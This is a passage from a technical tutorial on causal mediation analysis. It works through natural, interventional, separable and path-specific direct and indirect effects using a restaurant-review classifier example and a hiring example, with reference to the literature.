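The NDE is 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 and the NIE is 0.42 − 0.26 = 0.16. If a restaurant's waiters are all rude, hiring polite ones would add 0.28, provided diners went on judging the food as they do now. Keeping the rude waiters but getting each diner to judge the food as they would have with a polite waiter, perhaps by offering a free dessert, would add 0.16.

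In Pearl's example of sex discrimination in hiring, with men as the reference group, the NDE is the expected change in the hiring of men if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The NIE is the expected change if men received training that gave them the same distribution of qualifications as women.

The NIE also passes the test that subtraction failed. If 60% of diners like the food regardless of what the waiter does, F₁ and F₀ are the same for everyone, so the NIE is zero and the NDE equals the total effect of 0.32. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, apply a formal version of this test, which requires any measure of an indirect effect to be zero if, for each individual, either the exposure does not change the mediator or the mediator does not change the outcome. The NIE meets this requirement by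 definition, and they regard it as the most fundamental of the three measures they compare.

For a single review, the natural direct effect is sometimes easier to determine than the indirect effect. The review that describes poor service and poor food has an expected total effect of 0.6. It already shows the diner's opinion of the food after poor service, so its expected direct effect is 0.2 whatever equation governs diners' opinions. The remaining 0.4 is the expected indirect effect, which depends on the fussiness equation. It would be 0.6 if everyone who disliked the food after poor service would have liked it after good service. The direct effect is harder to determine for a review that describes good service and good food, because the review doesn't show whether the diner would have liked the food after poor service. Under the fussiness equation, half of such diners would have, so the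 expected direct effect is 0.3.

### The mediation formula

The averages in the table can be computed without knowing which diner is of which kind. Pearl derived them from quantities found in ordinary data, a result called the mediation formula. The derivation for the nested score Y(1, F₀) is as follows.

1. Sort the diners by the opinion of the food they would have after poor service, and average over the groups. In the group with F₀ = f, the nested score is simply Y(1, f):

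   E[Y(1, F₀)] = Σ_f E[Y(1, f) | F₀ = f] · P(F₀ = f)

2. Assume that F₀ carries no information about Y(1, f), so that the average for the group equals the average for all diners:

   E[Y(1, F₀)] = Σ_f E[Y(1, f)] · P(F₀ = f)

3. Replace E[Y(1, f)], which describes an experiment, with the mean score of existing reviews that have good service and food f. This is correct if neither service nor food shares a hidden cause with the score.

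4. Replace P(F₀ = f) with the share of existing reviews with poor service that have food f. This is correct if service and food share no hidden cause.

The result contains only observable averages and shares:

E[Y(1, F₀)] = Σ_f E[Y | S=1, F=f] · P(F=f | S=0)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. Subtracting the average score under poor service gives the direct effect, and the same steps with the two kinds of service exchanged give the indirect one:

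NDE = Σ_f (E[Y | S=1, F=f] − E[Y | S=0, F=f]) · P(F=f | S=0)

NIE = Σ_f E[Y | S=0, F=f] · (P(F=f | S=1) − P(F=f | S=0))

The NDE is an average of the two controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each opinion of the food is after poor service, so it is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. The NIE keeps the scores of the reviews with poor service and changes only the mix of food opinions. Good food becomes 40 percentage points more common and poor food 40 points less common, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16.

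### What the formula assumes

Chen and Lin list four independence assumptions behind the formula. For the restaurant they are:

1. Service and food have no common cause that the analyst has failed to measure.
2. Service and the score have no such common cause.
3. Among diners who received the same service, food and the score have no such common cause.
4. The opinion of the food that a diner would have after one kind of service is independent of the score their review would get after the other kind, with the food at any stated value. (This is the cross-world assumption. It is controversial because no experiment on service and food can check it.)

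The example satisfies all four. A coin decides the service, fussiness affects only the opinion of the food, and writing habits affect only the text. If the analyst has measured a common cause C, such as the quality of the management, the formula applies separately to the reviews at each level of C, and the analyst then averages the results:

E[Y(1, F₀)] = Σ_c P(C=c) Σ_f E[Y | S=1, F=f, C=c] · P(F=f | S=0, C=c)

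Assigning waiters at random removes common causes of service and the other variables, but food and the score can still share causes. In the previous section's example of cheerful diners, scores depended only on mood, so the true NIE is zero. After poor service, reviews with good food averaged 0.65 and reviews with poor food 0.4. If the analyst leaves mood out, the formula gives an NIE of 0.65 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.10. (The NDE formula gives the correct value, zero, but only because errors of −0.15 and 0.1 cancel in the weighted average.) If the analyst includes mood as C, the scores no longer vary with food at any level of C, and the formula gives an NIE of zero.

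The assumptions can be weaker than many textbooks suggest. Pearl objects to the common requirement that one set of characteristics, all measured before the treatment, should account for every common cause. A characteristic may come after the treatment as long as the treatment does not affect it, and different links may need different sets. An analyst of reviews could use management quality for the link between service and food, and the diner's mood on arrival for the link between food and score. But a variable that removes confounding from one link can restrict which variables will work for another. Pearl also complains that authors use "no unmeasured confounders" to mean several different things, and recommends drawing the graph and deriving the conditions from it.

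The formula also needs reviews of the relevant kinds to exist. *Causal Inference for Preprocessed Outcomes with an Application to Functional Connectivity* (Wang, Nabi and Risk, 2026), a study of how stimulant medication affects brain activity in autistic children, makes this a separate assumption called positivity, which requires every value of the mediator to have some chance of occurring under every treatment. In the earlier variant where good service makes every diner like the food, Y(1, F₀) needs the scores of reviews with good service and disliked food. Nobody writes such reviews, so the NDE could not be identified from the data. The NIE still could be, because it uses only the scores of reviews with poor service. It would be 0.5 − 0.26 = 0.24, out of a total effect of 0.64.

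### Why the two effects do not add up

In the example, the NDE and the NIE add up to 0.28 + 0.16 = 0.44, which is 0.08 less than the total effect. Both start from the rude waiter and change only one thing, the service for the NDE and the food for the NIE. Neither includes the extra 0.2 from having good service and good food together. The total effect includes it for the 40% of diners who get both only because the waiter is polite, which accounts for the missing 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

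The total indirect effect includes this extra. It is the same movement of the food, measured with good service in place:

E[Y(1, F₁)] − E[Y(1, F₀)] = 0.78 − 0.54 = 0.24

The NDE and the total indirect effect add up to the total effect, 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, because Y(1, F₀) cancels. If the service changes last, starting from Y(0, F₁), the direct effect is 0.78 − 0.42 = 0.36. This total direct effect and the NIE also add up to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

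Pearl's 2001 paper relates the total effect to the direct and indirect effects by reversing the change. When the waiter goes from polite to rude, the natural indirect effect is the change in score when the service stays good but the food changes to what it would have been with rude service. That is 0.54 − 0.78 = −0.24. The total effect of the original change is its NDE minus the NIE of the reverse change, or 0.28 − (−0.24) = 0.52. In a linear model without interactions, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effects, so the total effect is the sum of the NDE and NIE of the same change, as in the earlier variant without an interaction (0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36).

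The gap can be much larger than 0.08. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and who benefits from the treatment only when taking aspirin. The NDE is zero because it keeps aspirin use as it would be without treatment, and this patient would then take none. If aspirin alone does nothing, the NIE is also zero, yet the treatment cures the patient. The same would happen with a classifier that returned 1 when both service and food were good and 0 otherwise. For a diner who likes the food only after good service, the NDE and the NIE would both be 0 and the total effect would be 1.

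### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Papers use "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for both the 0.16 and the 0.24. Pearl's 2001 definition holds the exposure at its reference value, which gives 0.16. Chen and Lin, as well as Wang and colleagues, define the NIE as E[Y(1, F₁)] − E[Y(1, F₀)] in the restaurant's notation, which gives 0.24 and adds up with the NDE to the total effect. Robins and Greenland's older terms distinguish the two.

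| Quantity | Older name | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| E[Y(1, F₀)] − E[Y(0, F₀)] | pure direct effect (Pearl's NDE) | 0.28 |
| E[Y(1, F₁)] − E[Y(0, F₁)] | total direct effect | 0.36 |
| E[Y(0, F₁)] − E[Y(0, F₀)] | pure indirect effect (Pearl's NIE) | 0.16 |
| E[Y(1, F₁)] − E[Y(1, F₀)] | total indirect effect | 0.24 |

A reader can tell which one a paper means by checking which exposure value stays constant in the definition. If a paper says that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total, it is probably using 0.24.

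The same ambiguity appears in research on the inner workings of neural networks. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the field's notion of an indirect effect to both the 1992 and the 2001 papers. Its formula takes the output for some input and subtracts the output for the same input after a researcher has set one internal component to a different value. Suppose a component carried only the opinion of the food. For reviews with good service, giving the component its values under poor service yields 0.78 − 0.54 = 0.24. For reviews with poor service, giving the component its values under good service yields 0.26 − 0.42 = −0.16. The choice of starting input therefore determines which of the two conventions the formula follows. Researchers also sometimes set the component to zero or to its average over many inputs. Neither is the value the component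 would have taken after a change in service, so the result is not a natural effect.

Regression gives yet another value for the indirect effect, 0.192. According to Pearl, social scientists since the 1980s have generally estimated the effect of the exposure on the outcome, estimated it again with the mediator in the equation, and treated the difference as the indirect effect. In the example, fitting a linear formula without a product term gives coefficients of 0.328 for service and 0.48 for food, so the difference is 0.52 − 0.328 = 0.192. Multiplying the effect of service on food by the coefficient for food gives the same result, 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192.

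The 0.192 lies between the two indirect effects, and its position depends on how common good service is in the data, which is irrelevant. The coefficient for food falls between its effect under poor service (0.4) and under good service (0.6), and it moves towards the effect for whichever kind of service is more common. If 90% of the reviews had good service instead of half, the same method would give 0.23, even with the same diners and scores.

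### Four parts of the total effect

A finer division avoids the choice between conventions by keeping the interaction separate. It splits the total effect into the four parts that the previous section named when it explained why subtraction fails. Let I be the interaction, Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0), which is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.2 in the example. For each diner, the total effect is the sum of

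- the controlled direct effect with poor food: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- the reference interaction: I × F₀
- the mediated interaction: I × (F₁ − F₀)
- the pure indirect effect: (Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)) × (F₁ − F₀)

The reference interaction occurs only if the diner would like the food even after poor service. In that case, good service has a larger effect on the score, even though it has not changed the diner's opinion of the food. The mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect both occur only if good service changes that opinion, but the pure indirect effect does not require good service to be present.

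| Diner | Share | Controlled direct | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction | Pure indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the food either way | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Likes it only after good service | 40% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dislikes it either way | 20% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Each effect so far is a sum of columns. The NDE is 0.20 + 0.08 (reference interaction), and the total indirect effect is 0.08 (mediated interaction) + 0.16. The total direct effect is the sum of every column except the 0.16. The two interactions are equal here only because the share of diners who like the food after poor service (40%) happens to equal the share who like it only after good service.

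The two conventions differ in how they treat the mediated interaction. It seems indirect because it would vanish if the waiter did not change anyone's opinion of the food, but it also seems direct because it would vanish if the service were poor. Analysts who want to know how much of the total effect would disappear if opinions of the food stopped responding to the waiter should count it as indirect. Those who want to know what the change in opinions would achieve without a polite waiter should leave it out of the indirect effect.

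Two of the four parts depend on which value of the mediator serves as the baseline. If the baseline is good food instead of poor food, the controlled direct effect is 0.40 and the reference interaction is −0.12, because 60% of diners would dislike the food after poor service and each loses the extra 0.2. These two parts still sum to 0.28, and the other two are still 0.08 and 0.16. When a mediator has no obvious "absent" value, as with the noise level of a dining room, the analyst therefore has to choose a baseline and state it.

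They also depend on the scale of the score. Classifiers usually compute log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and convert them to a probability p at the end. Suppose every review in each of the four situations received that situation's mean score, and the score for good service and good food were 0.794 instead of 0.9. The interaction would still be about 0.09 on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale it would be zero, because good service would add 1.35 whether the food was good or bad. An analyst who reports an interaction has to say which output it refers to.

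### How much of the effect is mediated?

Many studies summarise mediation as a single percentage, the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the example, the same classifier, diners and reviews give a "proportion mediated" of 0.16 / 0.52 = 31% with Pearl's NIE, 0.24 / 0.52 = 46% with the total indirect effect, and 0.192 / 0.52 = 37% with the regression's estimate. Robins and Greenland's trial of both variables cannot separate direct from indirect effects when there is an interaction, but it still allows an estimate of how much of the exposure's effect disappears when the mediator is controlled. In the same example, that fraction is 0.32 / 0.52 = 62% if every diner dislikes the food and 0.12 / 0.52 = 23% if every diner likes it.

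For the classifier that returns 1 only when both service and food are good, the total effect of service is 0.8, because good service leads to good food 80% of the time and poor service always gives a score of 0. The NIE is zero, since better food doesn't change the score when service is poor. The NDE and the total indirect effect are both 0.4. The proportion mediated is therefore 0% when calculated from the NIE and 50% when calculated from the total indirect effect.

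A percentage also assumes that the parts point in the same direction. Suppose the concept is price instead of service, and another classifier's mean score is

Y = 0.5 − 0.24 × (high price) + 0.48 × (good food)

Diners complain about high prices, which lowers the score. They also judge food more favourably when it is expensive, with 90% judging it good at a high price and 40% at a low price. The two routes do not interact, so the conventions give the same values. The NDE is −0.24 and the NIE is 0.48 × 0.5 = +0.24. The average score is 0.692 at either price, so the total effect is zero and the proportion mediated (0.24/0) is undefined.

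The proportion mediated would be no more useful with slightly different figures. If 88% of diners judged the expensive food good, the total effect would be −0.0096 and the proportion mediated would be −2,400%. If 92% did, the proportion mediated would be 2,600%. With 300 reviews of expensive restaurants, the standard error of the share who judged the food good is nearly two percentage points, so sampling error alone could produce either result.

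Price changes the scores of individual diners' reviews even though its total effect is zero. If we assume, as with fussiness, that no diner likes the food less because it is expensive, then half of the diners would like the food only at the high price, and their scores rise by 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24. The other half would have the same opinion at either price, and their scores fall by 0.24. Pearl's example of the contraceptive pill, which has two opposite influences on thrombosis, has the same structure. Reporting the direct effect of −0.24 and the indirect effect of +0.24 separately shows that price matters to the classifier.

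Indirect effects can cancel between people, and reporting the direct and indirect effects separately does not solve this. Suppose a polite waiter charms one diner in five into liking the food and irritates another one in five into disliking it. Neither group would have felt that way with a rude waiter, and nobody else's opinion changes. The NIE is +0.4 for the first group and −0.4 for the second, so the average NIE is zero, and so is the average total indirect effect. Chen and Lin's test requires an indirect effect to be zero when no individual is affected through the mediator, but an average of zero does not prove that no individual is affected that way.

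## The cross-world assumption, and effects defined without it

The natural direct effect of 0.28 depends on the score Y(1, F₀), which combines a polite waiter with the opinion of the food that the same diner would have formed under a rude one. Statisticians call this a cross-world quantity, because its two halves belong to two different versions of the evening. To compute its average, the mediation formula relies on cross-world independence, the last of its four assumptions:

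Y(1, f) is independent of F₀, for each value f

Under the cross-world assumption, a diner's opinion of the food after poor service would not help predict their score after good service with the food set to f.

### Running the same evening twice

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe what it would take to observe a score like Y(1, F₀) for one person. In the restaurant, an experimenter would send a rude waiter, record the diner's opinion of the food, and then repeat the evening with a polite waiter while keeping the diner's opinion of the food as recorded. The second run is usually invalid because the diner has already eaten and remembers the first waiter. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, add that checking the independence assumption would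 take a trial that restores every condition between the two runs, which is rarely possible.

Randomizing the food as well does not help. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, observes that the experimenter could then not see how the service affects the food, which is one of the two links in the indirect effect. He concludes that experimenters can neither enforce nor falsify the assumption.

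Pearl's defence starts from the structural causal model. If the noise in each equation is independent of the noise in the others, cross-world independence follows, as it does in the restaurant example. As for experiments, Chen and Lin cite his slogan "Causation without manipulation? You bet!", a reply to the older principle that there is no causation without manipulation. Pearl also quotes a court's opinion that a discrimination case depends on whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Courts ask this question even though no experiment can answer it for one employee.

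A further defence is that realistic cases in which only the cross-world assumption fails are hard to think of. Robins and colleagues reply with a hypothetical study of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Some villagers join a trial that assigns the drug at random and gives them access to a clinic, which treats a side effect that can damage their sight. Other villagers have no clinic and decide for themselves whether to buy the drug. Outside the trial, people who are keener on medical care are more likely to take the drug, but their keenness cannot otherwise affect their sight because there is no clinic. Inside the trial, chance decides who takes the drug, and keenness affects sight through the clinic. Neither group shows confounding between the drug and sight. But keenness influences both the choice a person would make outside the trial and the sight they would have inside it, so cross-world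 independence fails.

### Food lovers

The restaurant can have the same problem. Suppose half the diners are food lovers. They judge the food on its merits even when the waiter is rude, and they write mostly about the food when the waiter is polite. After poor service, everyone writes mostly about the waiter.

| | Food lovers | Other diners | All diners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the food after poor service | 80% | 0% | 40% |
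| Like the food after good service | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Score after good service, food liked | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Score after good service, food disliked | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Score after poor service, food liked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score after poor service, food disliked | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column is the original example. An experimenter who assigned both the waiters and the opinions at random would find the same four mean scores as in ordinary reviews, with no sign of confounding. The mediation formula still gives 0.54 for Y(1, F₀). But the true average is 0.62, the mean of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 for the food lovers and 0.4 for the others. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.36 instead of 0.28, and the total indirect effect is 0.16 instead of 0.24.

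Without cross-world independence, the data still bound the direct effect. If everyone had good service and good food, the average score would be 0.9. The 60% of diners who would dislike the food after poor service can contribute at most 0.6 of that, so the 40% who would like it contribute between 0.3 and 0.4. By the same reasoning, the 60% contribute between 0 and 0.3 to the average of Y(1, F₀). That average therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the natural direct effect between 0.04 and 0.44. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting such bounds whenever possible, because wide bounds show how much a precise answer depends on the assumption.

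### When the outcome is a classifier's score

A classifier can score two texts in a row without the first affecting the second, whereas a diner cannot experience the same evening twice. Anyone can write a review that praises the waiter but gives the opinion of the food that the diner would have formed if the waiter had been rude. The classifier will score that review, so the output half of Y(1, F₀) is observable.

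*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a matching kind of experiment, which it credits to Raghavan and Bareinboim. The experimenter sends a changed value of a variable to some of its effects and the original value to the others. An editor does this by rewriting only the remarks about the waiter. The text then receives a new value of service, while the opinion of the food is still a response to the old one.

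The other half of the problem is finding F₀, which depends on the diner. An editor can read F₀ directly from a review of a rude waiter. For a review of a polite waiter, the editor needs a model of how diners judge food, such as the fussiness equation, because access to the classifier doesn't reveal F₀.

The average of Y(1, F₀) can be found without assuming cross-world independence. A coin decides the service, so the diners with rude waiters are a representative sample of all diners, and editing only their reviews gives this average. The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect then follow by subtraction.

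The method requires the edited review to be the one the diner would have written. A food lover's enthusiasm shows in the review only after good service, so an editor working from a review of a rude waiter cannot see it. If the editor writes what the average diner would have written, the result is again 0.54 instead of 0.62.

### Simulated diners

A simulator might supply the missing evening. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes building a "digital twin" of each person, a program that generates the person's outcomes with and without a treatment, using the same random noise for both. According to Laudy, this simulator "directly produces cross-world quantities by composition". In the restaurant example, it would generate the opinion of the food under a rude waiter, then pass that opinion to the step that writes the review after good service.

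Laudy's condition for trusting the result is that the simulator gets right both the distribution of the mediator given the treatment and the distribution of the outcome given the treatment and the mediator. He admits that this is "a different strong assumption, not a weaker one". It can also be insufficient. In the food lovers example, a simulator that left out food lovers but reproduced the 80%, the 40% and all four mean scores exactly would combine them into 0.54, when the true value is 0.62. Laudy acknowledges that combining the distributions adds untestable assumptions, much like those about how one person's outcomes under two treatments are related.

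*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates a model's predictions about interventions, which experiments can typically test, from its individual counterfactuals, which the analyst chooses. The fussiness equation for a simulated diner is one such choice. Likewise, the counterfactuals in LIBERTy are exact only for the world that Toker and colleagues invented.

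### Drawing the food at random

Interventional effects avoid the question of what each diner would have thought. They replace the diner's own opinion with a random draw from the opinions that diners in general form. Let G₀ be a draw from the opinions after poor service, which are good 40% of the time, and G₁ a draw from those after good service, which are good 80% of the time. The interventional direct and indirect effects are

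IDE = E[Y(1, G₀)] − E[Y(0, G₀)]

IIE = E[Y(1, G₁)] − E[Y(1, G₀)]

If the analyst has measured characteristics of the diners before the meal, each draw comes from diners with the same characteristics. Miles traces the idea to Robins in 2003 and its popularity to a 2014 paper by VanderWeele and colleagues. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017) work with several mediators, and *Nonparametric inference for interventional effects with multiple mediators* (2020) uses their notation to define a separate indirect effect through each of two mediators.

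In the original example, the IDE is 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 and the IIE is 0.78 − 0.54 = 0.24, the same as the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect. With food lovers, the natural effects are 0.36 and 0.16, but the interventional effects are still 0.28 and 0.24 because a random draw breaks the link between liking the food after poor service and being a food lover. The mediation formula therefore gives the correct interventional effects even when cross-world independence fails. An experimenter who could control the food could confirm these values by choosing the waiter with one lottery and the diner's opinion of the food with another.

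Interventional effects have a further use when the waiter affects the diner's mood, and mood affects both the opinion of the food and the score. Natural effects are then out of reach in general, even if the analyst has recorded every diner's mood. For Y(1, F₀), the opinion depends on the diner's mood after poor service and the wording on their mood after good service. As Andrews and Didelez explain, the two moods share the same background noise, so they are related, but the data never show both for one diner. Interventional effects need only how common each mood is after each kind of service. With M for mood,

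IIE = Σ_f (Σₘ E[Y | S=1, F=f, M=m] · P(M=m | S=1)) · (P(F=f | S=1) − P(F=f | S=0))

The inner sum is the g-formula for the average score when everyone has good service and food f.

### An indirect effect with nothing mediated

Miles introduced the requirement that an indirect effect be zero when no individual has one, and Chen and Lin apply it to the natural effects. Interventional effects can violate this requirement.

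Suppose half the diners write such long reviews that their remarks about the food fall past the classifier's length limit. Their opinion of the food always matches the quality of the service, but it does not affect the score. For the other half, the opinion of the food is a coin flip that the service does not influence, and the score equals that opinion, 1 for good and 0 for poor.

No review here has a mediated effect. In the first half, the service changes the opinion but the opinion does not change the score. In the second half, the opinion changes the score but the service does not change the opinion. Yet food is good in 75% of all reviews after good service (half of 100% plus half of 50%) and in 25% after poor service. Drawing opinions at random from the good-service reviews instead of the poor-service ones raises the average score in the second half from 0.25 to 0.75 and does not change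 the first half. The interventional indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two interventional effects add up to 0.25, although the total effect of service is zero. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) notes that they sum only to an analogue of the total effect, which also uses random draws.

An analyst who could recognise the long-winded diners in advance would draw opinions separately for each kind of diner, and the effect would correctly be zero. That solution fails when the service causes the difference between diners. Suppose a polite waiter charms half the diners. Of the diners who are not charmed, 10% like the food, and of those who are, 90% do. The score depends on the diner's opinion of the food only in reviews by uncharmed diners with polite waiters, where it equals that opinion. Those diners would have had the same opinion with a rude waiter, so again nobody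 has a mediated effect. But a polite waiter raises the share of diners who like the food from 10% to 50%, and the score responds to opinion in half the reviews, so the IIE is 0.2. Rude waiters charm nobody, so the analyst cannot sort their diners by charm. Miles constructs cases like this in which the IIE comes arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25. He also tries two ways of drawing the mediator within levels of a variable like charm, and neither fixes the problem.

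VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such examples and called them "extremely unusual", because the people whose mediator responds to the exposure would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles accepts that assuming some overlap between the groups removes the false alarm, but proves that the interventional indirect effect can still have the wrong sign. This happens if a third kind of diner joins the long-winded ones and the coin-flippers, making up 2% of the total, with the other two kinds at 49% each. The new diners like the food only when the waiter is rude, and their score equals their opinion. The only mediated effects are now negative and average −0.02 over all diners, but the interventional indirect effect is about +0.24.

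The number can still be read as a comparison of two policies. Miles gives an example from a study of HIV patients in Nigeria, which tested whether one combination of drugs led to more treatment failure than another because patients took their pills less reliably. The estimate was 0.0014 and not statistically significant. If exact, it would mean that with everyone on the first combination, failure would be 0.14 percentage points more common under the pill-taking pattern typical of that combination than under the pattern typical of the other. It would not be evidence that pill-taking explains the difference for any patient. A number of this kind may help a restaurant owner choose between two ways of running the kitchen, but it is not what an analyst needs to explain why one review got its score.

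### What happened and what the review says

Separable effects, which Robins and Richardson proposed in 2010, are defined by changing the exposure instead of the mediator. Robins and colleagues use cigarettes as an example. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in smoke cause heart attacks without affecting blood pressure. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers and every other harm of smoking, which is the cross-world combination. Once such cigarettes are on sale, a trial can compare them with ordinary ones without setting anyone's blood pressure. Until then, the mediation formula can predict the trial's result from data on smokers and non-smokers, provided that blood pressure and heart attacks have no unmeasured common cause.

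*Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses the same approach to separate the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia.

The following application to reviews is derived from the conditions of Robins and colleagues and is not a published result. Service has two components: what happened to the diner, and what the review says about it. In ordinary reviews the two match, just as nicotine and the other substances occur together in ordinary cigarettes. What happened affects the diner's opinion of the food. What the review says about the service affects the text directly, but it cannot affect that opinion because the diner writes the review after the meal.

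An experimenter can set the two components separately by sending a polite or rude waiter and then having an editor rewrite the remarks about the waiter. If the waiter's actual behavior affects the score only through the food, the average scores are as follows.

| What happened | What the review says about the waiter | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| rude waiter | rude | 0.26 |
| rude waiter | polite | 0.54 |
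| polite waiter | rude | 0.42 |
| polite waiter | polite | 0.78 |

Rewriting reviews of rude waiters to describe polite ones raises the score by 0.28, the natural direct effect. Changing the waiter raises it by 0.16 if the review still describes a rude one, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect, and by 0.24 if the review describes a polite one, which is the total indirect effect. After a rewrite, the reviewer has still been served by the rude waiter, and their opinion of the food still reflects that. Measuring an indirect effect therefore requires sending a different waiter or modeling what would have happened with one.

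The condition that what happened affects the score only through the food is the weak point, because a rude waiter can also affect the score through the tone of the review. Suppose that, when the food is poor, better service adds 0.2 to the score, of which 0.05 comes from a milder tone. If an editor replaces only the remarks about the waiter, the measured effect is 0.15. The analyst can have the editor soften the tone as well, or treat tone as another mediator.

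Audit studies of discrimination are a close parallel. In these studies, experimenters send employers CVs that differ only in a name associated with one race or another. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) describes these as interventions on the information that reaches a decision-maker, which leave the person's actual race and circumstances unchanged. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) discusses a proposal by Weinberger to treat the name as a signal of race that lies downstream of race itself. The proposal requires that such signals are not part of what race is, since otherwise nobody could change the signal without changing race. The corresponding requirement for reviews is easier to accept, because a waiter's behaviour is plainly distinct from a sentence about it.

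### When the three versions coincide

Chen and Lin compared the natural, interventional and separable indirect effects in 2025, each measured with the exposure present (0.24 in the example). When the exposure does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome, the mediation formula gives all three, but under different assumptions, with the fewest for the interventional effect. The interventional effect equals the natural effect if cross-world independence holds, or if service and food do not interact on average among diners with the same measured characteristics and the same F₀. No experiment on service and food can check either condition.

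The separable effect equals the natural one if the two components act separately in every individual, meaning that what happened never affects a diner's score except through the food, and what the review says never affects the diner's opinion. An experiment that sets the components separately can check this only on average, and Chen and Lin prove that this is not enough. For example, if the food lovers write more about the food whenever the review has to describe a polite waiter, even when the waiter was rude, the second row of the table becomes 0.62. The experiment then reveals the mediation formula's error and recovers the natural effect. If they write more about the food only when the waiter really was polite, the second row can remain 0.54. Every average then agrees with the formula and the separable indirect effect is 0.24, but the natural one is still 0.16.

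Chen and Lin still prefer the natural indirect effect, but they concede that its assumptions are untestable.

Chen and Lin also dispute one of Miles's theorems, giving a counterexample. Miles had claimed that the natural and interventional effects are equal when the exposure and the mediator have no average interaction, even if the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, as a waiter does by changing a diner's mood. Chen and Lin show that the natural indirect effect can still be computed in that case, as the total effect minus the controlled direct effect.

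Separable effects have a different problem with mood. Splitting service into what happened and what the review says does not determine which component mood belongs to, because mood affects the score through both the opinion of the food and the wording. An analyst can assign mood to the component that acts through the food, to the component that acts directly, or to a third component. Chen and Lin point out that none of these choices yields the whole effect that passes through the food without including other effects.

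## Effects along one chosen path through several concepts

If an analyst of restaurant reviews includes the diner's mood as well as service and food, service can affect the score in four ways: directly, through food, through mood, and through mood and then food. An indirect effect combines several of these. A path-specific effect is the part of the total effect that passes along a chosen set of arrows. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* describes it roughly as how much a change in the cause would change the effect if only the chosen path transmitted it.

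### Four routes from gender to a score

Hiring has the same structure as the restaurant with mood. Suppose a classifier scores CVs, and gender is 0 for women, the reference group, and 1 for men. The invented equations are:

- education = 0.5 × gender + noise
- experience = 0.2 × gender + 0.4 × education + noise
- score = 0.05 × gender + 0.3 × education + 0.5 × experience

The noise averages zero, so the average woman has 0 for education, experience and score. Each route adds the product of the numbers along it to the average man's score.

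| Route | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| gender → score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| gender → education → score | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| gender → experience → score | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| gender → education → experience → score | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total effect | | 0.40 |

Multiplication works because the equations are linear. Pearl's 2001 definition works for any equations. The analyst chooses a set of arrows and lets the change pass along them as usual. Every other arrow carries the value its starting variable would have had if the cause were at its reference value and the background state were the same. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this modified model.

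To find the effect along the path gender → experience → score, we compute experience with gender set to "man" but education kept at the value the candidate would have had as a woman. We then compute the score from that experience, with gender set to "woman" and the same education. Experience rises by 0.2 and the score by 0.10.

Holding variables fixed could not isolate this effect, because experience has to change. But some policies remove arrows from the causal graph, as in Pearl's case of a law against asking applicants about their gender. If nothing else on the CV indicated gender, the law would remove the direct route, and the gap in the example would shrink from 0.40 to 0.35.

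### The recanting witness

The route gender → education → score causes a problem because education has to take two values at once for the same candidate. The score has to depend on the education the candidate would have had as a man, while experience has to depend on the education the candidate would have had as a woman.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. The chosen route runs from the cause through this variable to the outcome, but the variable also has another path to the outcome outside the chosen route. Education is a recanting witness for the route that goes straight from education to the score and for the route that goes from education through experience. It is not one for the direct route or for the route through experience alone, because education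 keeps its reference value throughout on both of those routes.

Combining the two education routes also causes no problem, because education then has the man's value wherever it appears. The combined effect is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the condition as a rule that each arrow leaving the cause may carry only one value of the cause.

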